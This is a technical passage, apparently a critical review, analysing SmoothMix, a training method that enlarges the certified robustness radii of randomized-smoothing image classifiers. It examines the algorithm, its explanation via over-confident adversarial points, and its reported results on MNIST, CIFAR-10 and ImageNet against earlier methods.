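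These results are much weaker evidence that over-confidence keeps the radii small. An image with the average clean share of 66.4% has a certified radius of 0.21, while the average wrong point at distance 2 would allow a radius of up to 1.88. A wrong point at that distance would need a smoothed confidence of about 99.98% to limit the radius to 0.21.

Putting average shares into the formula understates the radii, however, because Φ⁻¹ rises steeply as the share approaches 1. Jeong and colleagues also certified a network of the same type trained only on noisy images at σ = 0.5. It classified 65.7% of the clean images correctly and had an average certified radius of 0.525, counting errors as zero, so the average over correctly classified images was about 0.80. A wrong point at distance 2 would limit an image's certified radius to 0.80 if the smoothed confidence at the wrong point were 99.2%.

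The averages don't show how many images have such a point nearby. The strongest wrong class could average 59.5% at distance 2 because it has exactly that share for every image, in which case the inequality would hardly matter. But it could also have a share of 99.2% for 40% of the images and 33% for the rest, and the inequality could then seriously constrain the first group.

Jeong and colleagues are inconsistent about how much they have established. In the abstract, they call over-confident points near the data "a cause of limited robustness", but when they introduce the training method, they only "hypothesize" that the mismatch in confidence is an important factor.

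### Would lower confidence at the wrong point help?

The position of the border between the two classes limits R(x), and high confidence at x̃ is a sign that the border can't be close to x̃. Even where the inequality is tight, it doesn't establish which of the two radii determines the other. In the example with d = 1.5, the wrong point's ball reaches to within 0.34 of x, so the classifier makes mistakes just beyond that distance. A search for the nearest error would find the same limit, or a stricter one, without using the confidence at x̃.

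Lowering the confidence at x̃ allows the border to move away from x but doesn't force it to. If the wrong class's share at x̃ fell from 99% to 60%, the largest possible R(x) would rise from 0.34 to 1.37. But the border could stay where it was, with the model predicting the wrong class by a smaller margin on the far side. R(x) would then remain at or below 0.34.

A uniform prediction at x̃ has a further limitation. The standard certified radius compares the true class with all the other classes together, so the Lipschitz property gives

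R(x) ≤ d + σ Φ⁻¹(p_A(x̃))

whichever classes receive the other votes. If ten classes split the votes equally, the true class has 10%, and at σ = 0.5 the limit is d − 0.64. In the example, replacing a wrong prediction at 99% with an even split would raise the limit from 0.34 to 0.86. But if the wrong class had 90% of the votes and the true class the other 10%, an even split would leave the limit unchanged.

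In the CIFAR-10 measurements, the true class has 24.3% of the votes at distance 2 on average, more than an even split would give it. An even split there would therefore make this limit slightly stricter, at 1.36 instead of 1.65, but neither limit is low enough to matter for a typical image. An even split does help under the full version of the certificate, which uses the runner-up's share, because no single rival is ahead. Under the standard certificate, a training method has to gain most of its benefit closer to x, by keeping the true class in the majority over a longer distance. SmoothMix trains on the half of the line nearer the clean image, where its targets can do this.

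### When the far image really shows another class

High confidence at a distant point is sometimes correct, because some adversarial images come to look like another class. Jeong and colleagues say this also happens with other robust classifiers. They call their adversarial examples "nearby", but note that these lie considerably farther away than the examples in standard adversarial training.

If x̃ really shows another class, a good classifier should be confident there, and the certified radii of the two images should share the distance between them. Cullen and colleagues make a related point about certificates, that the nearest change of class may be either an error or the true border between two kinds of object. Sharing the distance need not reduce the original image's certified radius much. With σ = 0.5, 100,000 samples can certify a radius of at most 1.9. If the images are 5 apart and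 the wrong-class point has that maximum radius, 3.1 remains for the original image, which is more than the procedure could certify for it anyway.

Some clean images should not have very high smoothed confidence. Jeong, Kim and Shin (2022) argue in *Confidence-aware Training of Smoothed Classifiers for Certified Robustness* that the base network could classify every noisy copy of a hard image correctly only by memorising the noise. A small radius at such an image may reflect how hard the image is, even if the search finds a confident wrong point nearby.

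### Testing the explanation image by image

A direct test would measure each correctly classified image's certified radius, the certified radius at a wrong point, and the distance between the two points. The sum of the radii divided by the distance would show what fraction of the distance they cover. If this ratio were close to 1 for many images, the inequality would be a real constraint. If most ratios were around 0.3, the small radii would need another explanation, such as a base network that makes too many mistakes on noisy copies of the clean image.

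The test would have to use fairly close points. With σ = 0.5 and 100,000 samples, two certified radii can add up to at most 3.8, so for pairs at distances of 4 and 5 the ratio would stay below 1 even if the votes at both points were unanimous. People would also have to look at the altered images and separate those that show another class from those that have only lost detail, since reducing confidence is justified only for the second group.

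High ratios would show that the room is scarce, but only a training experiment could show whether over-confidence is the cause. One network could train on noisy images alone, and a second could also learn softer predictions toward adversarial points. A third could learn the same soft targets at the same distances but in random directions, to control for the general effect of softer labels. If confident wrong points keep radii small, radii should grow more in the second network than in the third, and the second network's largest gains should be on images that had ratios near 1 in the first. These gains should come with lower confidence at the wrong points, measured at the same distances in all three networks.

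Jeong and colleagues carried out part of such an experiment. They compared two CIFAR-10 classifiers with σ = 0.25, one trained only on noisy images and the other trained by SmoothMix. For each, they measured the fraction of the line from the clean image to an adversarial example at which the prediction changes, and they report that SmoothMix improved the calibration between the two ends. However, they searched for adversarial examples separately for each network, so the lines may differ in direction and length, and a change at a larger fraction of the line doesn't necessarily mean a larger distance from the clean image. SmoothMix also increases the average certified radius compared with training only on noisy images, as the hypothesis predicts. But its loss changes predictions close to the clean image as well as farther out, so the increase can't be attributed to lower confidence at the far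 points alone.

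## How does SmoothMix push the points in between toward equal probabilities?

SmoothMix adds one term to the ordinary loss for training a base network on noisy images. For each training image, it searches for an adversarial example fairly far away and picks a random point on the half of the line between them that is nearer the image. It then trains the network to be less confident at that point than at the image. The majority vote and the certificate stay as Cohen and colleagues defined them.

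### The algorithm

Let F(u) be the softmax probabilities that the base network outputs for an image u, and let F_y(u) be the probability of class y. For a training image x with true class y, Jeong and colleagues compute the loss in five steps.

1. Draw m samples of Gaussian noise, δ(1), …, δ(m), and average the network's outputs over the noisy copies of x:

   F̂(x) = [F(x + δ(1)) + … + F(x + δ(m))] / m

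2. Start at x and take T steps of length α, each in the direction that most increases −log F̂_y. Call the endpoint x̃.

3. Draw λ uniformly between 0 and 1/2.

4. Form a mixed input and a soft target for it, where C is the number of classes and every class receives the λ/C:

   x_mix = (1 − λ)·x + λ·x̃

   y_mix = (1 − λ)·F̂(x) + λ/C

5. Add up two cross-entropies, each averaged over the m noise samples:

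   L = [loss of F(x + δ) against the label y] + η × [loss of F(x_mix + δ) against y_mix]

Gradient descent then updates the weights to reduce L. The first term is the usual training loss on noisy images, and η multiplies the second. On CIFAR-10, Jeong and colleagues use m = 2, T = 4 and η = 5. With these settings, the search takes eight gradient computations per image, and the weight update uses two noisy copies of x and two of x_mix.

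SmoothMix uses the target formula from Zhang and colleagues' mixup, but it blends an image with its own adversarial example rather than with an unrelated training image.

F̂(x) averages probabilities, whereas the smoothed confidence counts votes. This difference affects how the soft targets can change a certified radius.

### How the search leaves the image

The search direction comes from SmoothAdv, an earlier training method by Salman and colleagues, who stress that the search must average the probabilities before taking the logarithm. Suppose there are two classes, and the network gives the true class a probability of 0.9 on one noisy copy and 0.01 on another. The gradient of −log F̂_y then puts about 90% of its weight on the first copy, which the network still gets right. If the search averaged the logarithms instead, about 91% of the weight would go to the second copy. The network already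 gets that copy wrong, so changing it further adds no votes for the wrong class. Cohen and colleagues had tried attacks that average the logarithms and found them ineffective.

SmoothMix normalises the gradient, so only its direction matters. Without normalisation, the search would barely move away from images that the network classifies with near-certainty, because the gradient there is tiny.

Jeong and colleagues first define x̃ as the point that maximises the loss minus a penalty of β times the squared distance from x. They then drop the penalty, because T steps of length α can't lead farther than αT from x. They justify this by Lagrangian duality, the principle that a penalty on distance works like a limit on distance, but the correspondence is loose here. A penalised search would stop where the rise in loss no longer outweighed the extra distance. SmoothMix takes every step at full length,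 even after the prediction has changed, so the endpoint can lie well past the border between the classes.

In practice, αT limits how far the search can go, although Jeong and colleagues call it "unrestricted". On both MNIST and CIFAR-10, αT is 8σ (2, 4 and 8 for σ = 0.25, 0.5 and 1.0). They scale it with σ because more noise allows larger certified radii. If all the steps point the same way, x̃ lies 8σ from x and the mixed points lie up to 4σ away. The largest radius that 100,000 samples can certify is 3.8σ, so the mixed points cover every distance that can count toward a certificate and very little beyond.

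### Why the far end counts as uniform

Standard adversarial training would give x̃ the true class of x, but at these distances that label may be wrong. A change with an L2 norm of 8 can turn 64 pixels of an MNIST digit from black to white. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, turned a 3 into a 5 by changing only 20 pixels, which is an L2 distance of at most 4.5. A network that learns to answer "3" for every image within that distance would misclassify this 5.

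Tramèr and colleagues showed that this happens in practice. They tested a network that was proven to give the original label for 87% of MNIST test digits after any change of up to 0.4 per pixel. They altered digits within that limit to change what people saw. The network agreed with people on 60% of the digits altered by an algorithm and on 12% of those altered by hand.

Jeong and colleagues treat x̃ as an image that no longer shows the original class. In support, they cite a finding about smoothed classifiers in particular, from *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?* (Kaur, Cohen and Lipton, 2019). Kaur and colleagues changed ImageNet photographs to raise the score of a chosen wrong class. The changed photographs came to look like that class with a smoothed network, but not with an ordinary one.

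The support for the uniform label is stronger on CIFAR-10 than on ImageNet. Kaur and colleagues allowed an L2 distance of 40, which is about 0.10 per entry on a standard ImageNet input of 224 × 224 pixels. SmoothMix's limit of 4 for CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.5 is comparable, at 0.07 per entry. On ImageNet, however, SmoothMix takes a single step of length 8, or about 0.02 per entry. Most photographs should still show the same object after such a small change, so the uniform label is harder to defend as a description of the image.

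When the content of x̃ is unknown, a uniform prediction limits how large the loss can be. With ten classes, its cross-entropy is 2.30 whichever class is right. A prediction of 0.95 for one class, with the rest spread evenly, has a cross-entropy of 0.05 if that class is right and 5.19 if it is wrong. Uniform is still a poor label for an x̃ that plainly shows a dog, and SmoothMix deals with this by never training on points as far from the original input as x̃.

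### A worked example

Take ten classes, and suppose that F̂(x) gives the true class 0.80 and each of the other nine 0.022. With λ = 0.3, the target for the true class is

0.7 × 0.80 + 0.3/10 = 0.59

and the target for each other class is 0.7 × 0.022 + 0.03, or about 0.046. At σ = 0.5, the mixed input lies up to 1.2 from the clean image.

Suppose the network gives 0.95 to one wrong class on a noisy copy of the mixed input and spreads the remaining 0.05 evenly over the other classes. The gradient on each logit is again the prediction minus the target. The last column shows the gradient if the target instead gave the true class a probability of 1.

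| Class | Network's probability | SmoothMix target | Gradient | Gradient with the true label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confident wrong class | 0.950 | 0.046 | +0.904 | +0.950 |
| True class | 0.006 | 0.590 | −0.584 | −0.994 |
| Each of the other eight | 0.006 | 0.046 | −0.040 | +0.006 |

Training therefore lowers the wrong class's logit steeply, raises the true class's logit and slightly raises the other eight. With η = 5, the gradient on the wrong class becomes 4.52. At this point, SmoothMix lowers the wrong class's logit almost as strongly as training on the true label would. The two differ more once the network has recovered to a probability of 0.59 for the true class and 0.046 for each of the other nine. SmoothMix's gradient is then zero, while training on the true label still gives a gradient of −0.41 on the true class, which keeps raising its logit.

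The target also penalises confidence in the right class. Suppose a network's average prediction stays the same from x to the mixed input, with a probability of 0.80 for the true class. The network is already smooth along this stretch, but the gradient on the true class's logit is 0.80 − 0.59 = +0.21, so training lowers that logit. Jeong and colleagues write that the loss can act "only if there exists an overconfident" adversarial example nearby, but in this case it acts even if the prediction at x̃ is already uniform.

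The true class can get a lower probability without losing votes. If the network gives it the target probability of 0.59 on a noisy copy, that copy still counts as a vote for the true class, because 0.59 is more than half.

### Why λ stops at one half

Ordinary mixup allows any λ between 0 and 1. Jeong and colleagues limit λ to at most 1/2 because x̃ often clearly shows one of the classes in the dataset, and training the classifier to give such an image equal probabilities could harm it. Points on the half of the line nearer the original image are more likely to keep that image's content.

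Stopping there also keeps the true class's probability well above the others in every target. Mixing a prediction with the uniform distribution shrinks the gaps between classes but never changes their order. In the example above, the target at λ = 1/2 is 0.45 for the true class and 0.061 for each of the others. A network that met these targets would still give the true class the highest probability out to 4σ from the image. SmoothMix can therefore increase the certified radius even though it trains the network to be less confident. The targets move toward equal probabilities but never reach them, unless the prediction at the clean image is itself uniform.

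SmoothMix therefore never trains directly on the far endpoint x̃ (λ = 1), the only point where the target would be uniform. The added noise rarely reaches that region either, because the clouds of noisy copies around the halfway point and around x̃ overlap by only about 5% when the two points are 4σ apart. Any change in confidence at x̃ has to come from how the network extrapolates. If the true class's probability fell from 0.80 to 0.45 over the first half of the line and kept falling at the same rate, it would reach 0.10 at x̃, which is the uniform value. But the loss does not prevent a wrong class from rising sharply in the second half, much as adversarially trained networks switch to a confident wrong class just outside the ball in which they were trained. The search starts afresh each time an image comes up in training, but it covers about the same distance, so the loss still leaves out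 most of the second half. Confidence-calibrated adversarial training, by contrast, trains on the adversarial examples themselves.

Jeong and colleagues say that minimising the new term "directly corresponds to calibrating the high confidence" at x̃ and at the points in between. That claim is accurate for the points on the nearer half, but for x̃ itself it is a prediction about how the network will generalise.

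### How SmoothAdv treats the adversarial example

SmoothAdv applies adversarial training to the smoothed classifier. With F̂ as above, its search looks for

x̂ = the point within an L2 distance ε of x that maximises −log F̂_y

and training then fits the network to noisy copies of x̂ with the true label y. Salman and colleagues reuse the same noise samples in the search and in the weight update, which they say helps to stabilise the attack. On CIFAR-10, they tried values of ε from 0.25 to 2.

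Both methods use the same gradient, but SmoothAdv stays within a fixed ball and trains for full confidence in the true class there. Jeong and colleagues argue that a fixed ball is too restrictive for smoothed classifiers. If the classifier already has a certified radius of 1.5 at some image, a search within ε = 1 can't find any point with a different prediction. Training can still raise the probability of the true class inside the ball, but the loss never includes the confident wrong predictions outside it. A larger ε would reach them, but training would then give the true label to images that may no longer belong to that class. SmoothMix can search farther because it pushes the points in between toward equal probabilities instead of requiring full confidence in the true class.

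The two methods also treat the clean image differently. SmoothAdv replaces it with the adversarial example in the loss. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues, 2025) describes SmoothMix's new term as an auxiliary loss, used together with the usual loss on noisy copies of the clean image.

An optional setting, the one-step adversary, brings SmoothMix closer to SmoothAdv. It replaces x with x̃(1), the point the search reaches after its first step. The label term then trains the network to predict the true class on noisy copies of x̃(1), as SmoothAdv would after a one-step search, and the mixed inputs lie between x̃(1) and x̃. The option adds almost no computation, because the search has already computed both x̃(1) and the network's average prediction there.

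On CIFAR-10, the first step is 2σ long. If the path is straight and T = 4, the mixed points then lie 2σ to 5σ from the clean image instead of 0 to 4σ. The steps on ImageNet are much longer, so Jeong and colleagues move x̃(1) back to within 1.0 of the clean image before using it. They present the option as trading clean accuracy for robustness, and the example command in their published code turns it on. With the option on, the clean image no longer appears in either term of the loss.

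### Does the clean prediction stay in place?

According to Jeong and colleagues, the new term lowers confidence along the line "while keeping the original prediction" at x. It does this by using F̂(x), the network's own average prediction, as the target at λ = 0. If we treat the target as fixed, the gradient on the logits for one noisy copy is F(x + δ) − F̂(x), and these gradients average to zero over the m copies. Suppose that two copies give the true class probabilities of 0.9 and 0.7, so that F̂_y is 0.8. The new term's gradients on the true class's logit are +0.1 and −0.1, which pull the two predictions together without pushing the average logit up or down. The label term's gradients are −0.1 and −0.3, so it raises the true class's logit on both copies. At λ = 0, therefore, only the label term moves the average logit.

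But λ is almost never exactly zero. At its average value of 0.25, the target for the true class in the earlier example is 0.625 instead of 0.80. The network uses the same weights for every input, so training it to be less confident at a point near x can also change its output at x.

A small example for ordinary mixup shows how this can happen. *Unification and Optimization of Robust Supervised Learning* (2026) uses three inputs, −1, 0 and 1, with targets 1, 0 and 1, and a model of the form b + w·x². The model fits all three exactly when b = 0 and w = 1. But mixup also blends −1 and 1, and an equal blend gives the input 0 with a target of 1, although the real target at 0 is 0. Averaged over all blends, the gradient with respect to b is not zero at the perfect fit, so mixup training moves the model away from it.

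*Towards Understanding the Data Dependency of Mixup-style Training* (2021) also constructs a case in which mixup fails to minimise the loss on the original data, but it proves that under mild conditions a sufficiently flexible classifier can minimise both that loss and the mixup loss, which avoids such a conflict. A large enough network might seem to avoid the conflict in SmoothMix too.

The noise makes this unlikely. The network never sees x or x_mix themselves, only noisy copies, and the same noisy image can arise from either. When x̃ lies 8σ from x, the clouds of copies around x and x_mix overlap by 69% at λ = 0.1, by 32% at λ = 0.25 and by 5% at λ = 0.5. Where they overlap, the label term asks for full confidence in the true class and the new term asks for less. Consider a noisy image that is equally likely to come from x and from x_mix at λ = 0.1. In the running example, the targets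 for the true class are 1 and 0.73. With η = 5, the total loss is lowest at their weighted average:

(1 × 1 + 5 × 0.73) / 6 = 0.775

However flexible the network is, it has to make this compromise, because the copy could have come from either of the two images. The true class still leads by a wide margin, with a probability of 0.775, so it keeps its votes on an easy image like this one.

The new term is more likely to reinforce the network's mistakes on hard images. If the network's average prediction at x is 0.30 for the true class and 0.60 for a wrong one, the target at λ = 0.3 is 0.24 for the true class and 0.45 for the wrong one. The new term then trains the network to favour the wrong class at the surrounding points, with five times the weight of the label term that counters it. Replacing F̂(x) with the true label would avoid this by raising the target for the true class to 0.73. But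 the target would then no longer depend on how well the network handles each image, and Jeong and colleagues want robustness to vary from one image to another.

Sun, Mao and colleagues (2024) found in *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing* that robust training methods for smoothed classifiers, including SmoothMix, give the true class a smaller share of the votes on hard images than training with noise alone does. SmoothMix's push toward equal probabilities may contribute to this result.

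## What did SmoothMix gain, and at what cost to clean accuracy?

In Jeong and colleagues' 2021 experiments, SmoothMix gave a larger average certified radius than training on noisy images alone, on every dataset and at every noise level. The largest increase was 43%, on CIFAR-10. Clean accuracy ranged from half a percentage point higher to four points lower. Much of the drop came from the one-step adversary, the option that replaces the clean image in the training loss with an adversarial one.

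### Two measures of certified robustness

Jeong and colleagues trained a LeNet (a small convolutional network from the 1990s) on MNIST, a 110-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 and a 50-layer ResNet on ImageNet. They certified each network with the same σ they had used in training. They certified all 10,000 test images in each of MNIST and CIFAR-10, but only 500 ImageNet images, using 100,000 noisy copies of each.

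The certified accuracy at radius r is the share of test images that the smoothed classifier gets right with a certified radius above r. At r = 0 this is the clean accuracy, with abstentions counting as errors. The average certified radius (ACR) is the mean over all N test images, with zero for every image the classifier gets wrong:

ACR = (1/N) × Σ R(x) × [1 if the prediction at x is correct, 0 if not]

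If a classifier gets three of four test images right, with radii of 0.2, 0.8 and 1.4, and one wrong, with a radius of 1.0, its certified accuracy is 75% at radius 0, 50% at 0.5 and 25% at 1.0. The wrong image counts as 0 in the ACR, which is (0.2 + 0.8 + 1.4 + 0)/4 = 0.6.

The average certified radius (ACR) is the area under the curve of certified accuracy against radius, so the curve shows which radii a gain comes from. An image that the classifier newly gets right, but with a radius near zero, adds almost nothing to this area. ACR can therefore rise while clean accuracy falls, and Sun and colleagues have since argued that researchers should stop using ACR.

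### Results on all three datasets

The table compares noise training to SmoothMix with and without the one-step adversary. The new loss term has weight η = 5 on MNIST and CIFAR-10.

| Dataset | σ | ACR, noise only | ACR, SmoothMix | ACR, one-step | Clean, noise only | Clean, SmoothMix | Clean, one-step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.25 | 0.911 | 0.932 | 0.933 | 99.2% | 99.4% | 99.3% |
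| MNIST | 0.5 | 1.553 | 1.694 | 1.685 | 99.2% | 98.7% | 98.2% |
| MNIST | 1.0 | 1.620 | 1.820 | 1.823 | 96.3% | 93.7% | 93.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.25 | 0.424 | 0.553 | 0.548 | 76.6% | 77.1% | 74.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.5 | 0.525 | 0.715 | 0.737 | 65.7% | 65.0% | 61.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.0 | 0.542 | 0.725 | 0.773 | 47.2% | 47.1% | 45.1% |
| ImageNet | 0.5 | 0.733 | – | 0.846 | 57% | – | 55% |
| ImageNet | 1.0 | 0.875 | – | 1.047 | 44% | – | 40% |

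On CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.5, SmoothMix without the option raises the ACR by 0.190 and lowers clean accuracy by 0.7 points. Turning the option on raises the ACR by only another 0.022 and lowers clean accuracy by another 3.2 points. At σ = 0.25, the option lowers both.

The gain in clean accuracy at σ = 0.25, from 76.6% to 77.1%, is weak evidence that SmoothMix helps on clean images. The comparison uses one training run per method, and Sun and colleagues later reached 81.3% with noise training alone.

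The noise itself lowers clean accuracy far more than SmoothMix does. Ordinary networks classify about 94% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly, compared with 65.7% for the noise-trained classifier at σ = 0.5. A better training method can recover some of this accuracy by making a smaller σ sufficient. SmoothMix at σ = 0.25 has a higher ACR than noise training at σ = 0.5 (0.553 against 0.525), and its clean accuracy is more than 11 points higher. Its certified accuracy is also higher at every radius up to 0.75. But with σ = 0.25, 100,000 samples can't certify any radius above 0.95, so larger radii still require more noise.

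On MNIST at σ = 0.25, SmoothMix has almost no room to improve the ACR, because noise training already reaches 0.911 and the same limit of 0.95 applies. At σ = 1.0, SmoothMix raises the ACR from 1.620 to 1.823, but it also raises the error rate on clean digits from 3.7% to 6.7%. Certified accuracy is still lower at a radius of 1.0, where it falls from 79.8% to 77.5%. The two classifiers are about level at 1.25, and SmoothMix is better only at larger radii, such as 2.5, where certified accuracy rises from 10.9% to 29.3%.

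At σ = 1.0, a weaker setting with η = 1 and no one-step adversary achieves 83% of the ACR gain with about a quarter of the loss in clean accuracy. Its ACR is 1.788 and its clean accuracy is 95.5%.

Jeong and colleagues repeated the MNIST experiments with five random seeds. At σ = 1.0, the standard deviation of the ACR was about 0.002 for both noise training and SmoothMix, so chance can't explain an increase of 0.2. They reported single runs for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet because ACR had varied so little on MNIST. This is reasonable for comparisons with noise training, where the differences are large, but less so for competing methods that differ by a few thousandths.

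The ImageNet experiments are more limited. Jeong and colleagues used one search step and one noisy copy per image to save computation. They also kept the one-step adversary on throughout, so they have no result for the soft targets alone. They certified only 500 images, so the drop in clean accuracy from 57% to 55% at σ = 0.5 is about 10 images. The gains at large radii are clearer. At σ = 1.0, certified accuracy at a radius of 3.5 rose from 9% to 17%.

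### Other training methods came close

Noise training is the simplest baseline, and by 2021 several methods had already improved on it. Jeong and colleagues compared SmoothMix with four of them:

- Stability training penalises differences between the predictions on a clean image and on a noisy copy.
- SmoothAdv trains on adversarial examples of the smoothed classifier, with their correct labels.
- MACER increases an approximate version of the certified radius directly.
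- Consistency regularisation penalises disagreement between the predictions on different noisy copies of the same image.

These are the results on CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.5, with certified accuracy at three radii in the last columns.

| Training method | ACR | Clean accuracy | r = 0.5 | r = 1.0 | r = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise only | 0.525 | 65.7% | 42.8% | 22.0% | 8.3% |
| Stability training | 0.521 | 60.6% | 41.4% | 23.9% | 9.6% |
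| SmoothAdv | 0.684 | 65.3% | 49.9% | 33.7% | 19.5% |
| MACER | 0.691 | 64.2% | 49.9% | 34.8% | 20.2% |
| Consistency | 0.720 | 64.3% | 50.6% | 36.2% | 22.8% |
| SmoothMix | 0.715 | 65.0% | 49.2% | 34.5% | 23.5% |
| SmoothMix, one-step | 0.737 | 61.8% | 49.5% | 37.2% | 25.7% |

SmoothMix improves on noise training most at large radii. At a radius of 1.5, its certified accuracy is almost three times that of noise training. With the one-step adversary, SmoothMix has lower certified accuracy than noise training only at radii below about 0.2, and about 70% of its increase in average certified radius (ACR) comes from radii above 1.

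SmoothMix's margins over the best earlier method are small. Without the one-step adversary, it is level with consistency regularisation at σ = 0.25 (0.553 against 0.552) and slightly behind it at σ = 0.5. The improvement that Jeong and colleagues highlight in their introduction, from 0.720 to 0.737, requires the one-step adversary, and clean accuracy is then 2.5 points lower than with consistency regularisation. On ImageNet, SmoothMix leads SmoothAdv by 0.021 at σ = 0.5 and by 0.007 at σ = 1.0.

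The comparison with SmoothAdv also depends on how well each method was tuned. SmoothAdv used a search radius of 1.0 at every noise level on MNIST and CIFAR-10, although Salman and colleagues had tried values from 0.25 to 2. SmoothMix appears in four versions on MNIST and two on CIFAR-10, and the headline figures come from the best of them.

### Training cost

SmoothMix takes more computation than noise training because it has to search for an adversarial example for each image. On CIFAR-10, Jeong and colleagues used four search steps with two noisy copies, or eight gradient computations per image. The SmoothAdv networks in their comparison were trained with ten steps and eight noisy copies, or 80 computations per image.

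At these settings, SmoothMix's search therefore takes much less compute than SmoothAdv's. Consistency regularisation reaches nearly the same ACR as SmoothMix without any adversarial search. Adversarial search adds compute only during training.

### What the settings change

Jeong and colleagues varied the settings one at a time on MNIST at σ = 1.0, without the one-step adversary. The weight η of the new term mainly trades accuracy at small radii for accuracy at large ones:

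| η | ACR | Clean accuracy | r = 1.0 | r = 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise only | 1.620 | 96.4% | 79.9% | 10.8% |
| 1 | 1.789 | 95.5% | 80.7% | 24.1% |
| 2 | 1.810 | 94.9% | 79.6% | 26.6% |
| 4 | 1.820 | 94.0% | 78.3% | 28.7% |
| 8 | 1.817 | 93.4% | 77.3% | 29.3% |
| 16 | 1.812 | 92.9% | 76.6% | 29.6% |

Jeong and colleagues' claim that a larger η "consistently improves the certified robustness" holds at a radius of 2.5 but not at 1.0, where certified accuracy falls with every increase beyond η = 1. The average certified radius (ACR) peaks at η = 4. The best weight therefore depends on how large a change to the image the classifier has to withstand.

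The number of search steps hardly affects the ACR. The search takes T steps of length α, and Jeong and colleagues varied T while keeping αT at 8. The ACR was 1.785 with one step, 1.788 with two, 1.790 with four and 1.789 with eight. A single long step along the gradient at the clean image does almost as well as a search that corrects its direction seven times, so SmoothMix doesn't need to find the most confidently wrong point at that distance. Users could therefore use fewer steps to save compute during training.

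Increasing the number of noisy copies per image from one to four raised the ACR from 1.744 to 1.789 and clean accuracy from 94.5% to 95.5%. With eight copies, the ACR was almost unchanged at 1.788, but clean accuracy rose to 95.9%.

In the last ablation, Jeong and colleagues capped the distance that the search could cover:

| Cap on search distance | Farthest mixed point | ACR | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
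| 2 | 1 | 1.723 | 96.1% |
| 4 | 2 | 1.751 | 95.9% |
| 6 | 3 | 1.778 | 95.6% |
| 8 | 4 | 1.788 | 95.5% |
| None | 4 | 1.789 | 95.5% |

The SmoothMix paper concludes that the method works best with no cap on how far the search can go. But the uncapped search took eight steps of length 1, so it could not go farther than 8, and capping it at 8 is the same experiment apart from random variation. The results show that a cap of 8 is better than 2, 4 or 6, but not whether a longer search would help or hurt.

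### Does the gain come from lower confidence at the far points?

The capped searches offer some support for Jeong and colleagues' explanation that confident wrong points some way from an image keep its certified radius small, because searches that can reach more of those points raise ACR more. But a cap of 2 gives about 60% of the full gain, even though it keeps every mixed point within a distance of 1 from the clean image. The cap also changes the targets. The farthest mixed point always has a target halfway to uniform, so the target moves toward uniform four times as fast per unit of distance with a cap of 2 as with a cap of 8. The lower ACR with a smaller cap could come from this faster change as well as from the shorter reach.

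Jeong and colleagues tested the explanation more directly on CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.25, using what they call the equal-confidence mixing ratio. This is the smallest λ at which the prediction at

(1 − λ)·x + λ·x̃

changes from the correct class to another one. They searched for x̃ in 50 steps, up to a distance of 8, and measured the ratio for test images under a noise-trained classifier and one trained with SmoothMix.

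A very confident wrong prediction at x̃ tends to make the ratio small. In the earlier two-class example, the true class's lead in the logits fell at a constant rate from 4 at the clean image to −6 at the adversarial one, so the prediction changed at λ = 0.4. If the lead had ended at −4 instead, the prediction would have changed at λ = 0.5. Jeong and colleagues plot the distribution of the ratio for both classifiers and conclude that SmoothMix improves calibration between the two images, which by this measure means that the prediction changes later along the line.

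The explanation predicts a later change, but greater confidence at the clean image would also produce one. If the lead started at 6 and still ended at −6, the ratio would also be 0.5, with no reduction in confidence at the far end. SmoothMix does give clean images a larger average certified radius, so some of the shift could result from the improvement that the explanation is supposed to account for.

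The lines are also long compared with the certified radii. At σ = 0.25 no certified radius can exceed 0.95, which is 12% of a line of length 8. On such a line, moving the change from λ = 0.3 to λ = 0.4 would shift it from a distance of 2.4 to 3.2, and both distances are far beyond any radius the procedure could certify. A shift there therefore doesn't measure an increase in certified radius, though it may accompany one.

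The most useful experiment missing from the paper and its appendix would keep the same mixed points and change only their targets. One version would use the network's average prediction on the clean image, F̂(x), as the target all along the line, with no uniform part. If the ACR rose just as much, the benefit would come from making predictions agree along the adversarial direction, and the push toward equal probabilities would be unnecessary. A second version would use the true label, to test whether these distances are too large for ordinary adversarial training.

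The uniform part may not be essential. Consistency regularisation uses only noisy copies of the clean image, with no adversarial search or soft targets at distant points, yet it matches SmoothMix's ACR on CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.25 and 0.5 when the one-step adversary is off. SmoothMix has a similar effect when λ is close to zero. The one-step adversary trains for full confidence away from the clean image and raises the ACR further at σ = 0.5 and 1.0, so lower confidence cannot explain all of the 0.737.

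But agreement between noisy copies can't be the whole explanation either. SmoothMix kept 73% of its gain on MNIST with only one copy per image, when there is no disagreement between copies for the loss to reduce. Something about training along the adversarial line helps, either the softer target or just the comparison with the prediction at the clean image.

Jeong and colleagues could also have repeated their vote measurements at distances of 1 to 5 on a network trained with SmoothMix. If the strongest wrong class still received around 80% of the votes at a distance of 5, something other than lower confidence at the far points would have to explain the larger certified radii. The trained models they released are for ImageNet, so measuring this on CIFAR-10 would first require retraining the network with their published code.

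## Do all inputs benefit, and how does the method compare now?

SmoothMix does not help every image. Compared with training on noisy images alone, it raises certified accuracy at large radii but lowers clean accuracy, so easy images become more robust while more of the hard ones are misclassified. The average certified radius (ACR) can still rise, so Sun and colleagues call it a poor measure of progress.

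A survey covered 13 publications on randomized smoothing from four leading conferences between 2020 and 2024. Ten of them changed the base network or its training and claimed the best results so far. Seven of those ten, including SmoothMix, based this claim on a higher average certified radius (ACR) without showing higher certified accuracy at every radius.

### Why the average favours easy images

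Sun and colleagues call an image easy if the true class gets more than half the votes, and hard if it gets fewer. A hard image adds nothing to the ACR, so raising its share of correct votes from 10% to 49% does not change the average.

For easy images, the certified radius σΦ⁻¹(p) rises more and more steeply as the share p approaches 1. Its slope is σ/φ(Φ⁻¹(p)), where φ is the density of the standard normal distribution. The slope is 2.5σ at a share of 50%, 5.7σ at 90%, 38σ at 99% and about 300σ at 99.9%. Raising the share from 99% to 99.9% corrects only 9 of 1,000 noisy copies, but it adds about 0.7σ to the radius, as much as raising the share from 0% to 76%, which corrects 760.

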